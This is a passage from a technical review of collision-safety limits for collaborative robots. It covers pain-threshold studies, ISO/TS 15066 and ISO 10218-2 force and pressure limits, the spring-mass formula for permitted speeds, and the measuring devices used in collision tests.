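Han, Park and colleagues, the Korean group behind two of the pinching studies, also built a pendulum. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), they used it to test 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the deltoid and the thigh. The pendulum weighed about 13 kg and struck with either an aluminium wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm or an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. The first impact was at 0.8 m/s, and the team limited the speed to 2 m/s.

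Unlike in the Magdeburg group's tests, the body parts were free to move, as they would be in a real accident. The men sat for blows to the arm and stood holding a support for blows to the thigh. The force took between 29 and 41 milliseconds on average to reach its peak. The only visible injuries were two cases of reddened skin, both from the wedge hitting the thigh.

The next table compares the 75th percentiles with the limits in ISO/TS 15066. The men-only values for Behrens and colleagues come from setting x = 1 in their model.

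| Source and contact | Deltoid (N) | Thigh (N) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | 300 | 440 |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder | 272 | 311 |
| Han and colleagues, wedge | 168 | 255 |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disc, men only | 143 | 248 |
| Behrens and colleagues, foam disc, women and men | 115 | 204 |

All the measured values are below the standard's limits. In the Magdeburg study, the highest threshold on the deltoid with the foam disc was 232 N, compared with a limit of 300 N, although the pendulum's top speed may have prevented higher readings.

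Han and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies mainly to contact area and the fixed body parts, and also mention sex and the impactor's material. Sex explains more of the gap than they suggest. On the thigh, the wedge value is only 3% above the Magdeburg value for men. On the deltoid, the gap is still 17%, and the cylinder values are clearly higher at both places.

Contact area does not explain the rest of the difference very well. A hard wedge should hurt at a lower force than a soft foam disc, but the wedge used in Korea took more force to cause pain. The groups also struck different parts of the thigh. Han and colleagues struck the middle, while the Magdeburg group struck a third of the way from the kneecap to the hip. The volunteers may also have had different ideas of when a blow becomes painful, as volunteers did in the earlier pinching studies.

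The forces measured in the Korean study are probably slightly too low as well. The sensor sat behind the impactor, so it did not register the force needed to slow the impactor down. Behrens and colleagues corrected for this. Han and colleagues did not, because they considered only the small force that keeps the pendulum on its curved path and ignored its braking when it hits the body. The same correction would raise their values by about 4% for the wedge and 6% for the cylinder.

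Their paper is also inconsistent in places. The text describes the deltoid as less sensitive than the thigh, but the tables show the reverse. The paper also gives the speed steps as 0.1 m/s in one place and 0.5 m/s in another. The midpoint between two blows is much less precise with the larger steps.

Han and colleagues also tried to measure pressure but discarded the readings because the film did not cover the whole contact surface and they suspected it was too slow. Speed was probably less of a problem in Magdeburg, where the film took about 2,070 readings per second, or roughly 60 during a rise of 30 milliseconds. However, the film again left the corners of the block uncovered, so the impact pressures also depend on estimates.

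### Fixed limbs, single points and healthy workers

A blow exerts much more force on a body part that is fixed in place than on one that is free to move. Zanella and colleagues describe a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses joined by a spring. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. In this model, a 16.5 kg pendulum produces about three times as much force on a fixed forearm as on a free one at the same speed, because the free arm moves out of the way.

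Behrens and colleagues recorded the force at which pain began, not the speed, so it matters less for the thresholds that a fixed arm reaches a given force at a lower speed. However, in the same model, the blow to the fixed arm also takes about three times as long to reach its peak, and earlier research suggests that longer loads hurt at lower forces. The Magdeburg limits may therefore be somewhat strict for an arm that can swing away. The effect is probably modest, since changing the weight of the pendulum also changes the duration of the blow and had little influence on the thresholds.

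Behrens and colleagues argue that their tests still represent free impacts because the pendulum bounced back, even though the arm was fixed. For an exact match, they would have had to set the pendulum's mass to the effective mass of each body part, which they considered too much work for so many body parts. A 2 kg pendulum hitting a fixed forearm, for example, would produce the same force as an extremely heavy robot hitting a free one.

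A more serious weakness is that each limit comes from a single point, at most a few centimetres across. Pain thresholds can vary substantially within a small area, and the team concludes that its limits apply only to the points it tested. On the upper arm, for example, the proposed limit for a blunt impact is 110 N on the deltoid but 150 N on the bone just above the elbow, and nobody tested the skin in between. A robot can hit any part of the upper arm, so a cautious designer would use the lower limit for all of it.

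Behrens and colleagues had no evidence that their foam disc resembles the surfaces people meet at work. They designed it themselves because they found no suitable model in earlier studies. They also did not repeat the same impact test on another day, so they could not measure how much a person's threshold for a blow changes between sessions. They point to pinching studies in which such changes were small compared with the differences between people, but they did not check whether this holds for impacts.

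All the volunteers were of working age (16 to 67), and physicians had excluded anybody whose health problems could cause complications or distort the results. Behrens and colleagues considered age less important than sex, while Behrens and Elkmann found that age had a moderate effect. Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people had lower pain thresholds. The proposed limits may suit healthy adults working in a factory, but they could be too high for an 85-year-old living in a care home.

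## How pain data became force, pressure and speed limits

ISO published ISO/TS 15066 in February 2016, more than three years before the Magdeburg group finished its tests. The committee had the Mainz results for slow pressure, but Behrens and Pliske note that no complete set of verified limits existed at the time, so most of the values were provisional. The specification converts a force into a robot speed by modeling a collision as two masses joined by a spring.

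### The limits for each part of the body

The specification has pressure limits for 29 body points and force limits for 12 larger regions. A fingertip and a palm, for example, have different pressure limits but share the force limit for hands and fingers.

The table shows six of the 12 regions. The pressures and forces come from DGUV, which notes that ISO/TS 15066 uses the same values. A range means the region contains several points with different limits. The last two columns are for calculating speeds. They come from the specification's model of the body, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

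| Body region | Pressure, pinching (N/cm²) | Force, pinching (N) | Force, impact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no value | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no value | 75 | 4.4 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
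| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |

The pressure limits also double for impacts, except on the head.

The effective mass of a body part can differ greatly from its weight. According to Zanella and colleagues, an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away.

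### Pain for pressure, injury for force

The pressure limits are the Mainz 75th percentiles, rounded to the nearest 10 N/cm². For example, 125 N/cm² for the forehead became 130, and 246 N/cm² for the thigh became 250.

The force limits come from the injury literature and mark where slight injury begins, not where pain begins, so a robot could stay within a force limit and still hurt most of the people it squeezes.

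The later measurements by Behrens and Pliske suggest that this would happen on most of the body. At every point they tested in 10 of the 12 regions, the force limit for pinching is higher than the force at which three quarters of their volunteers felt pain. The gap is widest at the shoulder joint, where three quarters felt pain by about 70 N but the limit is 210 N. The exceptions are the lower legs and the hands. On the hands, the limit of 140 N is at or below the measured value everywhere except the base of the thumb.

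### Why the limits double for an impact

People generally tolerate a short load better than a long one. DGUV took the size of the difference from two older papers, a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and a 2003 German study of crushing points. It reports that the literature supports a factor of at least two, and usually more, so two was meant to be a cautious choice, but DGUV now describes the factors as estimates that can be checked against the Magdeburg results.

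In pendulum tests by Behrens and Pliske, the factor for blunt force was below two at most points, so doubling the pinching limit often sets the impact limit too high. The problem is worst where the pinching limit is already high. The impact limit for the back and shoulders is 420 N, nearly four times the 110 N at which three quarters of the volunteers felt pain from a blow to the shoulder joint. The hands are again better protected, because their impact limit of 280 N is below the measured value at seven of nine points.

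### The head and face

The specification gives no impact factor for the skull, forehead and face. DGUV says the workplace layout should rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse of the robot. Where this can't be fully achieved, head contacts must be kept to a minimum and measured.

Sources disagree about which limit those measurements should meet. Zanella and colleagues apply the pinching limit to impacts as well, so their limit for the face is 65 N. Behrens and Elkmann read the specification as forbidding any impact to the head or neck. That reading conflicts with DGUV's table, which allows impacts to the neck at twice the pinching force. DGUV does forbid contact with the larynx, so a designer would be wise to keep the robot away from the whole neck.

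### What Annex M kept

Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 kept the 2016 limits and the title of the annex it replaced, "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact". Zanella and colleagues therefore say that engineers can use either document for these limits.

ISO changed the material around the limits. ISO/TS 15066 had only one annex. In the new standard, ISO added Annex N on validation and a clause on verifying biomechanical limits. The new standard also has more legal weight in Europe. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed it in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so authorities now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the safety requirements it covers under the EU's Machinery Directive.

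The limits may change again. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard in its own right. DIN lists a project for the successor to ISO/TS 15066 that covers contact with moving machine parts as well as robots, so the next limits could apply to many more machines.

### From a force to a speed

A designer planning a robot's movements needs to know how fast it can go, which a force limit alone does not show. The specification connects the two with a model in which the robot and the body part are solid masses and the tissue between them is a spring. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

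1. A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a body part with effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The spring has stiffness k.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, this speed is m_R × v ÷ (m_R + m_H). The force F is at its highest at this moment.
3. By then, the two masses together have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
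4. The spring has stored this energy, which for a spring under force F is F² ÷ 2k.

Setting the two energies equal gives F = v√(μk), or, for the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit:

v = F/√(μk)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, and when a heavy robot hits a light hand, μ is close to the mass of the hand.

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as the payload, including the tool and the workpiece, plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 22 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload has an effective mass of 22 ÷ 2 + 1 = 12 kg.

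Suppose this robot hits a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. If the hand is free to move, μ is 1 ÷ (1/0.6 + 1/12) = 0.571 kg. If the hand is trapped against a table, it cannot move away and acts like an infinitely heavy object, so μ is the robot's full 12 kg. The highest speeds are:

- for a free hand at the impact limit, 280 ÷ √(0.571 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s;
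- for a trapped hand at the impact limit, 280 ÷ √(12 × 75,000) ≈ 0.30 m/s;
- for a trapped hand at the pinching limit, 140 ÷ √(12 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 m/s.

The robot can move at about walking pace if the hand is free, but only at about a ninth of that speed if it must stay within the pinching limit for a trapped hand. At 1.35 m/s, the robot has about 11 J of kinetic energy, but only 0.52 J goes into compressing a free hand, because the hand moves out of the way. At 0.30 m/s, the robot has only 0.52 J, but a trapped hand absorbs all of it.

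Trapping makes less difference to the allowed speed when the body part is heavy. For a thigh, the same robot could move at 0.61 m/s if the leg is free and 0.28 m/s if it is trapped and the pinching limit applies. Nearly all of this drop comes from the lower force limit, because the specification treats a standing person's leg as hard to move even when it is free.

If a robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, its speed has to be set for the worst case, the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated the resulting limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg by the specification's estimate. The highest speed would be 0.15 m/s if the head is free to move and 0.10 m/s if it is trapped. Both limits are below 0.25 m/s, which IBF Solutions gives as the 2025 standard's maximum for a robot's reduced-speed function.

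### Pressure and stiffness in the formula

The same formula works for a pressure limit if F is that limit multiplied by the contact area. The impact limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 2 × 190 = 380 N/cm². If the pressure is spread evenly over a contact area of 0.6 cm², the force limit is therefore 228 N, which lowers the speed limit for a free hand from 1.35 to 1.10 m/s.

According to DGUV, the force limits come from injury literature and apply whatever the contact area. This doesn't fit the suggestion by Zanella and colleagues that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. They believe the force limits assume an area of no more than 1 cm². On the back of the hand, the force limit is stricter than the pressure limit once the area exceeds 0.74 cm² (280 N ÷ 380 N/cm²). Enlarging the contact beyond that reduces the pressure but does not permit a higher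 speed, because doubling the speed would still double the force.

They also describe the permitted speed as inversely dependent on stiffness, but it varies with 1/√k, so tissue that is twice as stiff reduces the speed by 29%, not by half. The last form of their speed equation leaves out a factor of two and puts the stored energy U outside the square root. The correct form is v = √(2U/μ). For the free hand above, the printed version would give 0.69 m/s instead of 1.35 m/s. The earlier steps of their derivation are correct.

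### Whether the collision has to be inelastic

ISO/TS 15066 assumes that collisions are fully inelastic, meaning the robot and the person do not bounce apart, and that all the lost kinetic energy goes into the tissue. Critics have objected that real collisions are partly elastic, which could make the limits unreliable.

Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound. In the example with the free hand, the robot and hand are both moving at about 1.29 m/s when the force reaches its peak of 280 N. They then continue together at that speed if the collision is fully inelastic, or the hand flies off at about 2.6 m/s if it is perfectly elastic, but the peak force is the same in both cases.

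This changes the justification for the formula but not the speeds it gives. The derivation still requires that no energy is lost before the peak, which is only approximately true of living tissue. The formula also covers only the first contact, and a hand that leaves the robot at 2.6 m/s could then hit something else.

### How heavy the robot really is

Half the moving mass plus the payload is a single number for the whole robot, but an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. Engineers with a full model of the arm can calculate the effective mass m_u in a direction u:

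1/m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here M describes the arm's inertia in terms of its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm moves.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi call the specification's mass estimate conservative, meaning that it is too high and slows the robot unnecessarily. Zanella and colleagues agree that it usually is, but warn that in some postures the estimate is too low, so the permitted speed is too high. Rustler and colleagues found such a case close to the base of their UR10e.

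The estimate of the robot's effective mass affects the speed limit much more for some body parts than for others. Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass at points throughout its workspace, in 20 directions at each point. Compared with the average speed limit based on those masses, the specification's estimate gave a limit 10% lower for a free hand but 44% lower for a thigh. A hand is so light that it largely determines the reduced mass, whereas the robot's mass dominates when the body part is heavy or trapped.

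Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which would allow higher speeds under the formula. They tested it in simulation. A real controller would have to act very quickly, because in the spring model the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds.

### A brief blow to a trapped hand

In a critique of ISO/TS 15066, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification defines its two types of contact inconsistently. It first defines pinching as contact with a body part that cannot move away, but later adds that the force must last for an extended time. If a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately backs off, the contact meets the first definition but not the second.

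Engineers apply the impact and pinching limits in different ways. Kirschner and colleagues quote an Austrian white paper that treats contact of up to half a second as an impact if the person can withdraw afterwards. Behrens and Elkmann read the specification as forbidding fast blows to a trapped body part. DGUV applies both limits to the same contact, so the initial peak force must stay below the impact limit and the force that remains must stay below the pinching limit. This is the most practical reading because it matches how the force changes during a real pinch.

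The most dangerous mistake is to treat contact with a trapped hand as an impact and also use the mass of a free hand. This would allow the robot in the example to move at 1.35 m/s. At that speed, according to the spring model, it would hit the trapped hand with nearly 1,300 N, more than four times the impact limit.

Kirschner and colleagues checked the formula on four robots, using a fixed measuring device set up to represent a trapped hand. They treated the hand as infinitely heavy and aimed for the impact limit of 280 N. They did not run the robots at the speeds for a free hand because they expected forces above the 500 N that the device could withstand. Each robot hit the device at a central position in its workspace and at one further out.

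| Robot and mass estimate | Effective mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force, central (N) | Force, outer (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, specification | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| KUKA iiwa 14, specification | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5, specification | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |
| Franka Emika, specification | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| Franka Emika, calculated | 2.9 | 0.55 | 413 | 347 |

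Seven of the ten forces were above 280 N, even though the speeds in the paper are 8–10% lower than the formula gives for that force. At those speeds, the formula predicts only about 255 N. The TM5 exceeded that by about 170 N at the central position. The team had expected the formula to overestimate the force, because they used the mass of the whole robot, including parts that do not move.

For the Franka, replacing the specification's rule of thumb with the more detailed calculation nearly halved the estimated mass and allowed a higher speed, which pushed both forces well above the limit. If the measuring device behaved like a simple spring with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the forces at the central position correspond to a mass of about 7 to 7.5 kg, more than either estimate.

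A likely reason is that the formula treats the robot as a freely moving mass, but a real arm has motors that can keep pushing until the controller detects the collision and stops them. Kirschner and colleagues say a realistic model would need to include the robot's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance, and they recommend measuring such collisions rather than relying on the formula. Their results do not test the formula for a free hand, because the device could not move away.

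They also report that the formula overestimated the force on a person's back by more than 100 N in most cases. However, the speeds in their table are well below those the formula gives for a back. For the UR10e and a trapped back, they list 0.28 m/s, whereas the formula gives 0.68 m/s. One would expect forces below the 420 N limit at such speeds, so this part of the study provides little evidence about the formula.

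### Whether tissue behaves like a spring

In the model, doubling the force on the tissue doubles the compression. Measurements by Behrens and Pliske suggest that real tissue becomes stiffer as it compresses. When they slowly pressed their aluminium block into the back of the non-dominant hand, pain began at an average of 45 N and a depth of 4.3 mm. In impacts with the same block, the averages were 88 N and 6.4 mm. The force roughly doubled, but the depth increased by only about half. Stiffening with depth may not be the only reason, because the two tests used different volunteers and tissue may also resist more when the load is fast.

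Tissue that stiffens as it is compressed absorbs less energy before the force reaches a given level. If the force rose with the square of the depth, for example, the tissue would store a third less energy than a linear spring with the same force at the same depth, and the permitted speed would be about 18% lower.

The stiffness value has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. A force of 88 N at a depth of 6.4 mm corresponds to about 14 N/mm, less than a fifth of the specification's 75 N/mm. At 14 N/mm, the formula would allow more than twice the speed. That speed would be too high for most robot surfaces, because a small block sinks in further than a broad one, the hand may have shifted slightly in its cushions, and the tissue would be stiffer at 280 N than at 88 N. Even so, the specification's value for the hand is probably cautious, which may offset some of the error from treating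 the tissue as linear.

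## Whether the onset of pain is the right limit

The speed formula is useful only if the limit put into it is appropriate. Behrens and colleagues based their proposed limits on the onset of pain, but asked whether such low limits justify the lost productivity. They called for a debate about basing future standards on the onset of injury.

### The case for pain onset

Supporters of a pain limit argue that pain comes before injury, that researchers can measure it without harming anybody, and that the limit leaves a margin for error.

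The Magdeburg tests, which caused no visible injuries, support the claim that pain comes before injury. The bruises in Mainz make that claim less certain when a machine presses the same spot repeatedly.

Measuring pain is also safe enough for large studies. Behrens and Pliske report that an insurer covered their volunteers from 2015 to 2019 and never had to settle a claim. This is a reason to base the limit on pain rather than serious injury, but not to choose pain over bruising, which researchers can also study ethically. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots*, a page from the Magdeburg institute that built the pendulum, describes tests with ethics approval that end at moderately severe pain or a harmless minor injury, such as slight swelling or a bruise under unbroken skin. According to the institute, accident insurers, robot makers and users agreed that a person should suffer nothing worse than such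 an injury after a human error or technical fault.

The margin between the onset of pain and injury matters because a real collision rarely matches the test. The worker may be more easily injured than the volunteers, or the robot may hit a bonier spot a few centimetres away. Zanella and colleagues note that accurate data on mild injuries are largely unavailable, so the lower pain threshold serves as a cautious substitute for an injury threshold.

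### Mood, attention and slow robots

Pain is subjective, and Behrens and colleagues accept that emotional and neural factors can shift a person's threshold. Their volunteers practised telling pain from discomfort, but the team could not check how accurately each person judged the difference. Volunteers also knew they could end the test at any time, which may make a blow easier to bear than one from a robot at work.

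This objection is weaker than it seems. In Mainz, people's average pain thresholds hardly changed when a second examiner repeated the tests a week later. KAN (2014), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, also recommended defining severity by the measured load that causes pain, not by the pain itself. The contact limits already work this way, so although mood can affect the experiments behind a limit of 140 N, nobody at the workstation has to judge whether that force hurts.

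The loss of speed is a more serious drawback. In the spring model, tripling the force limit triples the permitted speed, so the 12 kg robot could approach a trapped hand at 0.45 m/s instead of 0.15 m/s, with nine times the kinetic energy. Whether that is worth an occasional bruise depends on how often collisions happen and on who decides, since the extra speed benefits the employer rather than the worker who is bruised.

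### How much more force causes a bruise

Behrens and colleagues estimate that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the limit for the onset of pain. They base this on a few early studies, including a 2014 pilot that two of them ran. According to *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design*, the pilot consisted of 17 collision experiments on four people, with impacts to the lower arm, upper arm and shoulder.

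If the factor of three is right, the current limits protect some parts of the body from bruising much better than others. On the back of the hand, three quarters of people feel pain from a blunt blow of about 250 N, so bruising would begin at about 750 N, far above the impact limit of 280 N. At the shoulder joint, the same share feel pain at about 100 N, so bruising would begin at about 300 N. This is below the impact limit of 420 N, so a robot that meets the standard could still bruise someone there.

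Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) point out in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* that nobody had verified the assumption that pain limits prevent injury. To test it directly, they struck 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared.

Behrens and Elkmann described what appears to be the same study in 2019, when it had 21 volunteers. The four places were the deltoid, the upper arm bone, the forearm muscle and the back of the hand. The team waited more than seven days before each increase, compared with only seconds in the pain study. The robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler supported the work, and both could benefit from higher limits.

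The 2023 paper compares existing pain limits with the 25th percentile for injury, the load that would cause a bruise or swelling in a quarter of people. The pain limits gave suitable protection, but not everywhere on the body. The test is fairly lenient, because a collision at a pain limit just below that percentile could still injure almost a quarter of the people hit. A stricter percentile would be hard to estimate from 22 people, since the most easily injured tenth is only about two people.

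A pain limit can allow bruising even if everyone feels pain before they bruise. The limit is usually set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so it reflects people who are relatively insensitive to pain, and a load that just starts to hurt them may already bruise someone more delicate. The 2019 presentation states that the force and pressure thresholds for pain exceed those for injury, which, taken literally, contradicts the threefold estimate. The use of the 75th percentile might explain that statement.

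No such data exist for most of the body. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of earlier work on the hand, with nine entries on the onset of pain and two on broken bones, but only one on bruising.

### Why crash and cadaver data do not fill the gap

Injury research is a large field, but little of it concerns blows as mild as a collaborative robot's. KAN commissioned a search of 245 databases for work published since 1945. The researchers evaluated 1,036 papers and found specific links between load and injury in 100 of them, but only 37 were relevant to collaborative robots.

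Most of the other studies were designed to answer different questions, such as what kills people in car crashes or breaks their bones. Researchers can study fractures on cadavers, but a cadaver cannot feel pain or develop a bruise as a living person does. The loads are also much heavier:

- Carpanen, Kedgley and colleagues (2019) struck 21 cadaver hands for *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading*. The risk of injury reached 50% at 3,000 or 4,200 N, depending on the finger joint, which is more than ten times the impact limit for a hand.
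- Sosa and Moure (2023) simulated blows of 7 to 10 J to the back of the hand in *Simulation of low-energy impacts on the human hand*, looking for broken bones. In the spring model, a free hand absorbs only about 0.5 J when the force reaches the impact limit.
- *Injury Risk for the Hand and Forearm Under Loading* covers the hands and forearms of people holding ballistic shields. The impacts to the hand were at about 16 m/s, 13 times the top speed of the Magdeburg pendulum.

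Results like these show roughly where bones start to break. A robot could stay far below those loads and still cause a painful bruise.

### Limits based on energy

Much of the crash research expresses injury as the energy that tissue absorbs before it fails. Zanella and colleagues explain that researchers load a sample until it breaks and calculate the area under the force-deformation curve. If force rises in proportion to deformation, the area is half the peak force multiplied by the deformation. A sample that breaks at 2,000 N after stretching by 10 mm has absorbed ½ × 2,000 × 0.01 = 10 J. In tests on skull bone, this energy varied less with loading speed than the peak force did.

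Energy is convenient for robot designers because a controller can calculate the arm's kinetic energy from its speed and effective mass, while the force depends on what the arm hits. In two blows that Behrens and Elkmann filmed, the pendulum had similar kinetic energy, about 8 and 10 J, and the volunteers rated the pain at 3 and 4. But the peak forces were 928 and 292 N, and the peak pressures were 80 and 366 N/cm². Two blows are too few to generalize from, but across the study only power density, the energy released per unit of area and time, seemed independent of the impactor's shape.

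Total energy alone cannot predict pain. Zanella and colleagues point out that the same energy causes sharp pain from a needle but little or none from a foam ball. It must also be clear whether an energy limit applies to the robot's kinetic energy or to the much smaller share that goes into compressing a free hand.

The largest set of energy data made for robots comes from pigs' feet. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) combined earlier results with 1,080 new tests of glancing blows. They swung an aluminium wedge, a pointed edge or a thin sheet at a foot on a second pendulum, which could recoil like an arm. Blows at 70° to the surface caused 80 skin cuts and six tendon injuries, compared with 27 cuts and one tendon injury at 45°. Blows at 45° caused more grazes, 31 compared with 19. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*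 (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier tests without glancing blows, in which cuts and injuries to bones or tendons were unlikely below 0.5 m/s.

For each type of injury, the 2026 paper sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused it. This is not the energy that would injure 5% of people, because it depends partly on which blows the team chose to test, and the weakest of the new ones already had about 0.7 J. Pig skin also differs from human skin, and Kirschner and colleagues note that heat treatment during slaughter makes it tougher. The tests add useful information about sharp objects, which most pain studies leave out, but tests on dead tissue cannot show where pain or bruising starts.

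### A draft that sets limits by type and frequency

ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/DTR 21260, 2025) combines limits for force, pressure and energy. It covers moving machinery in general and sorts contacts by type and by how often they can happen to the same person.

| Group | Type of contact | How often | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Energy (J/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
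| G1 | Impact, below pain | Any number of times | 44 | 56 | 0.18 |
| G2 | Impact, above pain | At most once a day | 120 | 150 | 1.0 |
| G3 | Pinching, below pain | Any number of times | 22 | 28 | none |
| G4 | Pinching, stronger than G3 | At most once a day | 43 | 54 | none |

A fifth group covers sliding contact, such as a machine part brushing past an arm. Its limit on sideways force per unit of area is 5 N/cm² for a single slide and 2.5 N/cm² for rubbing that lasts more than half an hour.

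The draft accepts that a G2 contact may cause minor bruising. Limiting such contacts to one a day per person makes sense given the bruises seen at Mainz, but the limit would be difficult to enforce because most machines cannot detect whether they have already hit the same person that day.

Even so, the draft is stricter than the current robot limits. It would allow 120 N in an impact to the hand and 43 N in a pinch, compared with 280 and 140 N in ISO/TS 15066. One reason is that it sets the same limits for everything from the shoulders down, from a tough palm to a soft belly. The force limits also match the pressure limits multiplied by the draft's minimum contact area of 0.8 cm² (150 N/cm² × 0.8 cm² = 120 N), which makes them very cautious for a broad, padded surface.

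The energy limit would rarely matter for a hand, because the force would usually reach 120 N first. Over the minimum area, G2 allows 0.8 J. In the spring model, that energy produces a force of 120 N only if the tissue has a stiffness of about 9 N/mm, close to the ISO/TS 15066 value for the abdomen. That specification treats a hand as about eight times as stiff, so it would reach 120 N after absorbing 0.1 J. The 12 kg robot could then hit a trapped hand at no more than about 0.13 m/s, compared with 0.30 m/s under the current impact limit.

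None of these numbers is in force. Voting on the draft ended in September 2025, and ISO referred it back to committee in February 2026. ISO had not published the report by May 2026.

### People and body parts missing from the data

The main studies tested only healthy people of working age, and none covered the eyes or larynx. ISO's draft avoids part of this problem by applying only to adults and excluding contact above the shoulders.

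A pain limit may not work, even in principle, for some of the people missing from the volunteer studies. Diabetes can damage nerves so badly that a person feels an injury late or not at all. People who take blood thinners bruise more easily, so their margin between pain and injury may be smaller. Kirschner and colleagues call for injury data that account for age and other medical factors, which would require many more experiments.

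Pain tests on children would be much harder to justify, so researchers will probably have to rely on models. DGUV's *Investigation of Lacerations Using Finite Element Simulations* describes a computer model of skin wounds from blunt blows. The researchers built it into a model of a three-year-old's head and simulated an accident like a fall against the edge of a table. Researchers need measurements to check such models. DGUV reports a separate pilot of 276 drop tests on samples of skin, fat and muscle, using four differently shaped objects. These tests can show when tissue tears, but not when a child would feel pain.

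### Robots in homes and care

ISO 10218-2 does not cover household robots, and some of its assumptions fail in a home, though its limits may look like a convenient starting point for makers of these robots. A gripper at an adult's hip height is nearly level with a small child's head, and the standard has no impact limit for the head. Keeping people's heads out of the robot's reach is realistic at a workstation but not in a kitchen with a toddler.

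A frail person may also be hurt more by falling than by the blow. ISO's draft explicitly excludes falls and heart attacks that follow a contact, so a robot could meet every limit in it and still knock somebody down.

Care robots may also need to touch people on purpose. Lifting a 60 kg person takes about 590 N, almost 14 times the G4 force limit, but spread over 500 cm² of padding, that force produces an average pressure of only about 1.2 N/cm². The draft therefore allows as much force as the lift requires.

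Until researchers have better data on children and frail adults, makers of home and care robots should aim well below the adult pain limits. A light arm with soft padding helps because it reduces the force and pressure of a blow, whoever it hits.

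## Inside the measuring device: spring, pad, force sensor and pressure film

In a collision test, a measuring device takes the place of the body part. ISO calls it a pressure-force measurement device. Most models combine a spring and a rubber pad with two sensors, one for the total force and one for the pressure at each point.

### The path of a blow

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project on robot safety, describes the usual construction. From the top down, a blow passes through:

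1. a pressure film or thin electronic sheet, which records how hard the robot presses at each point;
2. a rubber or foam pad, which imitates skin and soft tissue;
3. a rigid plate on linear guides, which can move only in line with the spring;
4. a spring, which imitates the deeper give of the body part;
5. a load cell on the housing, which measures the force coming through the spring.

If a robot presses with 150 N on a device with a 75 N/mm spring, the spring shortens by 2 mm and the load cell registers 150 N. Software then filters the signal and reports the highest force.

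When a blow lands at an angle, part of its force pushes against the guides and never reaches the load cell. This sensitivity to angle contributed to the scatter in the measurements that Rustler and colleagues made with a CBSF-75-Basic.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the specifications of the same model. The device measures forces from 20 to 500 N with an error of up to 3 N and takes 1,000 readings per second. It starts recording when the force reaches 20 N and continues for five seconds, so it misses the very beginning of each blow, but this doesn't affect the maximum.

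### Choosing the spring and pad

The tester changes the spring and pad to suit the body part. Pads differ in thickness and in Shore A hardness, a scale based on how far a blunt point sinks into rubber. A car tyre is roughly 65 on this scale and a rubber band is 25 to 30. DGUV recommends three pads, each for several body regions.

| Pad hardness (Shore A) | Thickness (mm) | Body regions and spring stiffness (N/mm) |
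|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | Skull and forehead (150), face (75), hands and fingers (75), neck (50), lower arms (40), chest (25), pelvis (25) |
| 30 | 14 | Lower legs (60), thighs and knees (50), back and shoulders (35), upper arms (30) |
| 10 | 21 | Abdomen (10) |

Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) explain in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* that a hard pad represents thin tissue over bone. Softer, thicker pads suit fleshier places. For the back of the hand, the tester fits a 75 N/mm spring and the hardest pad. *IROS2022 collision experiment data* describes a test in which a device from the safety company Pilz represented a calf, using a 60 N/mm spring and a Shore 30 pad.

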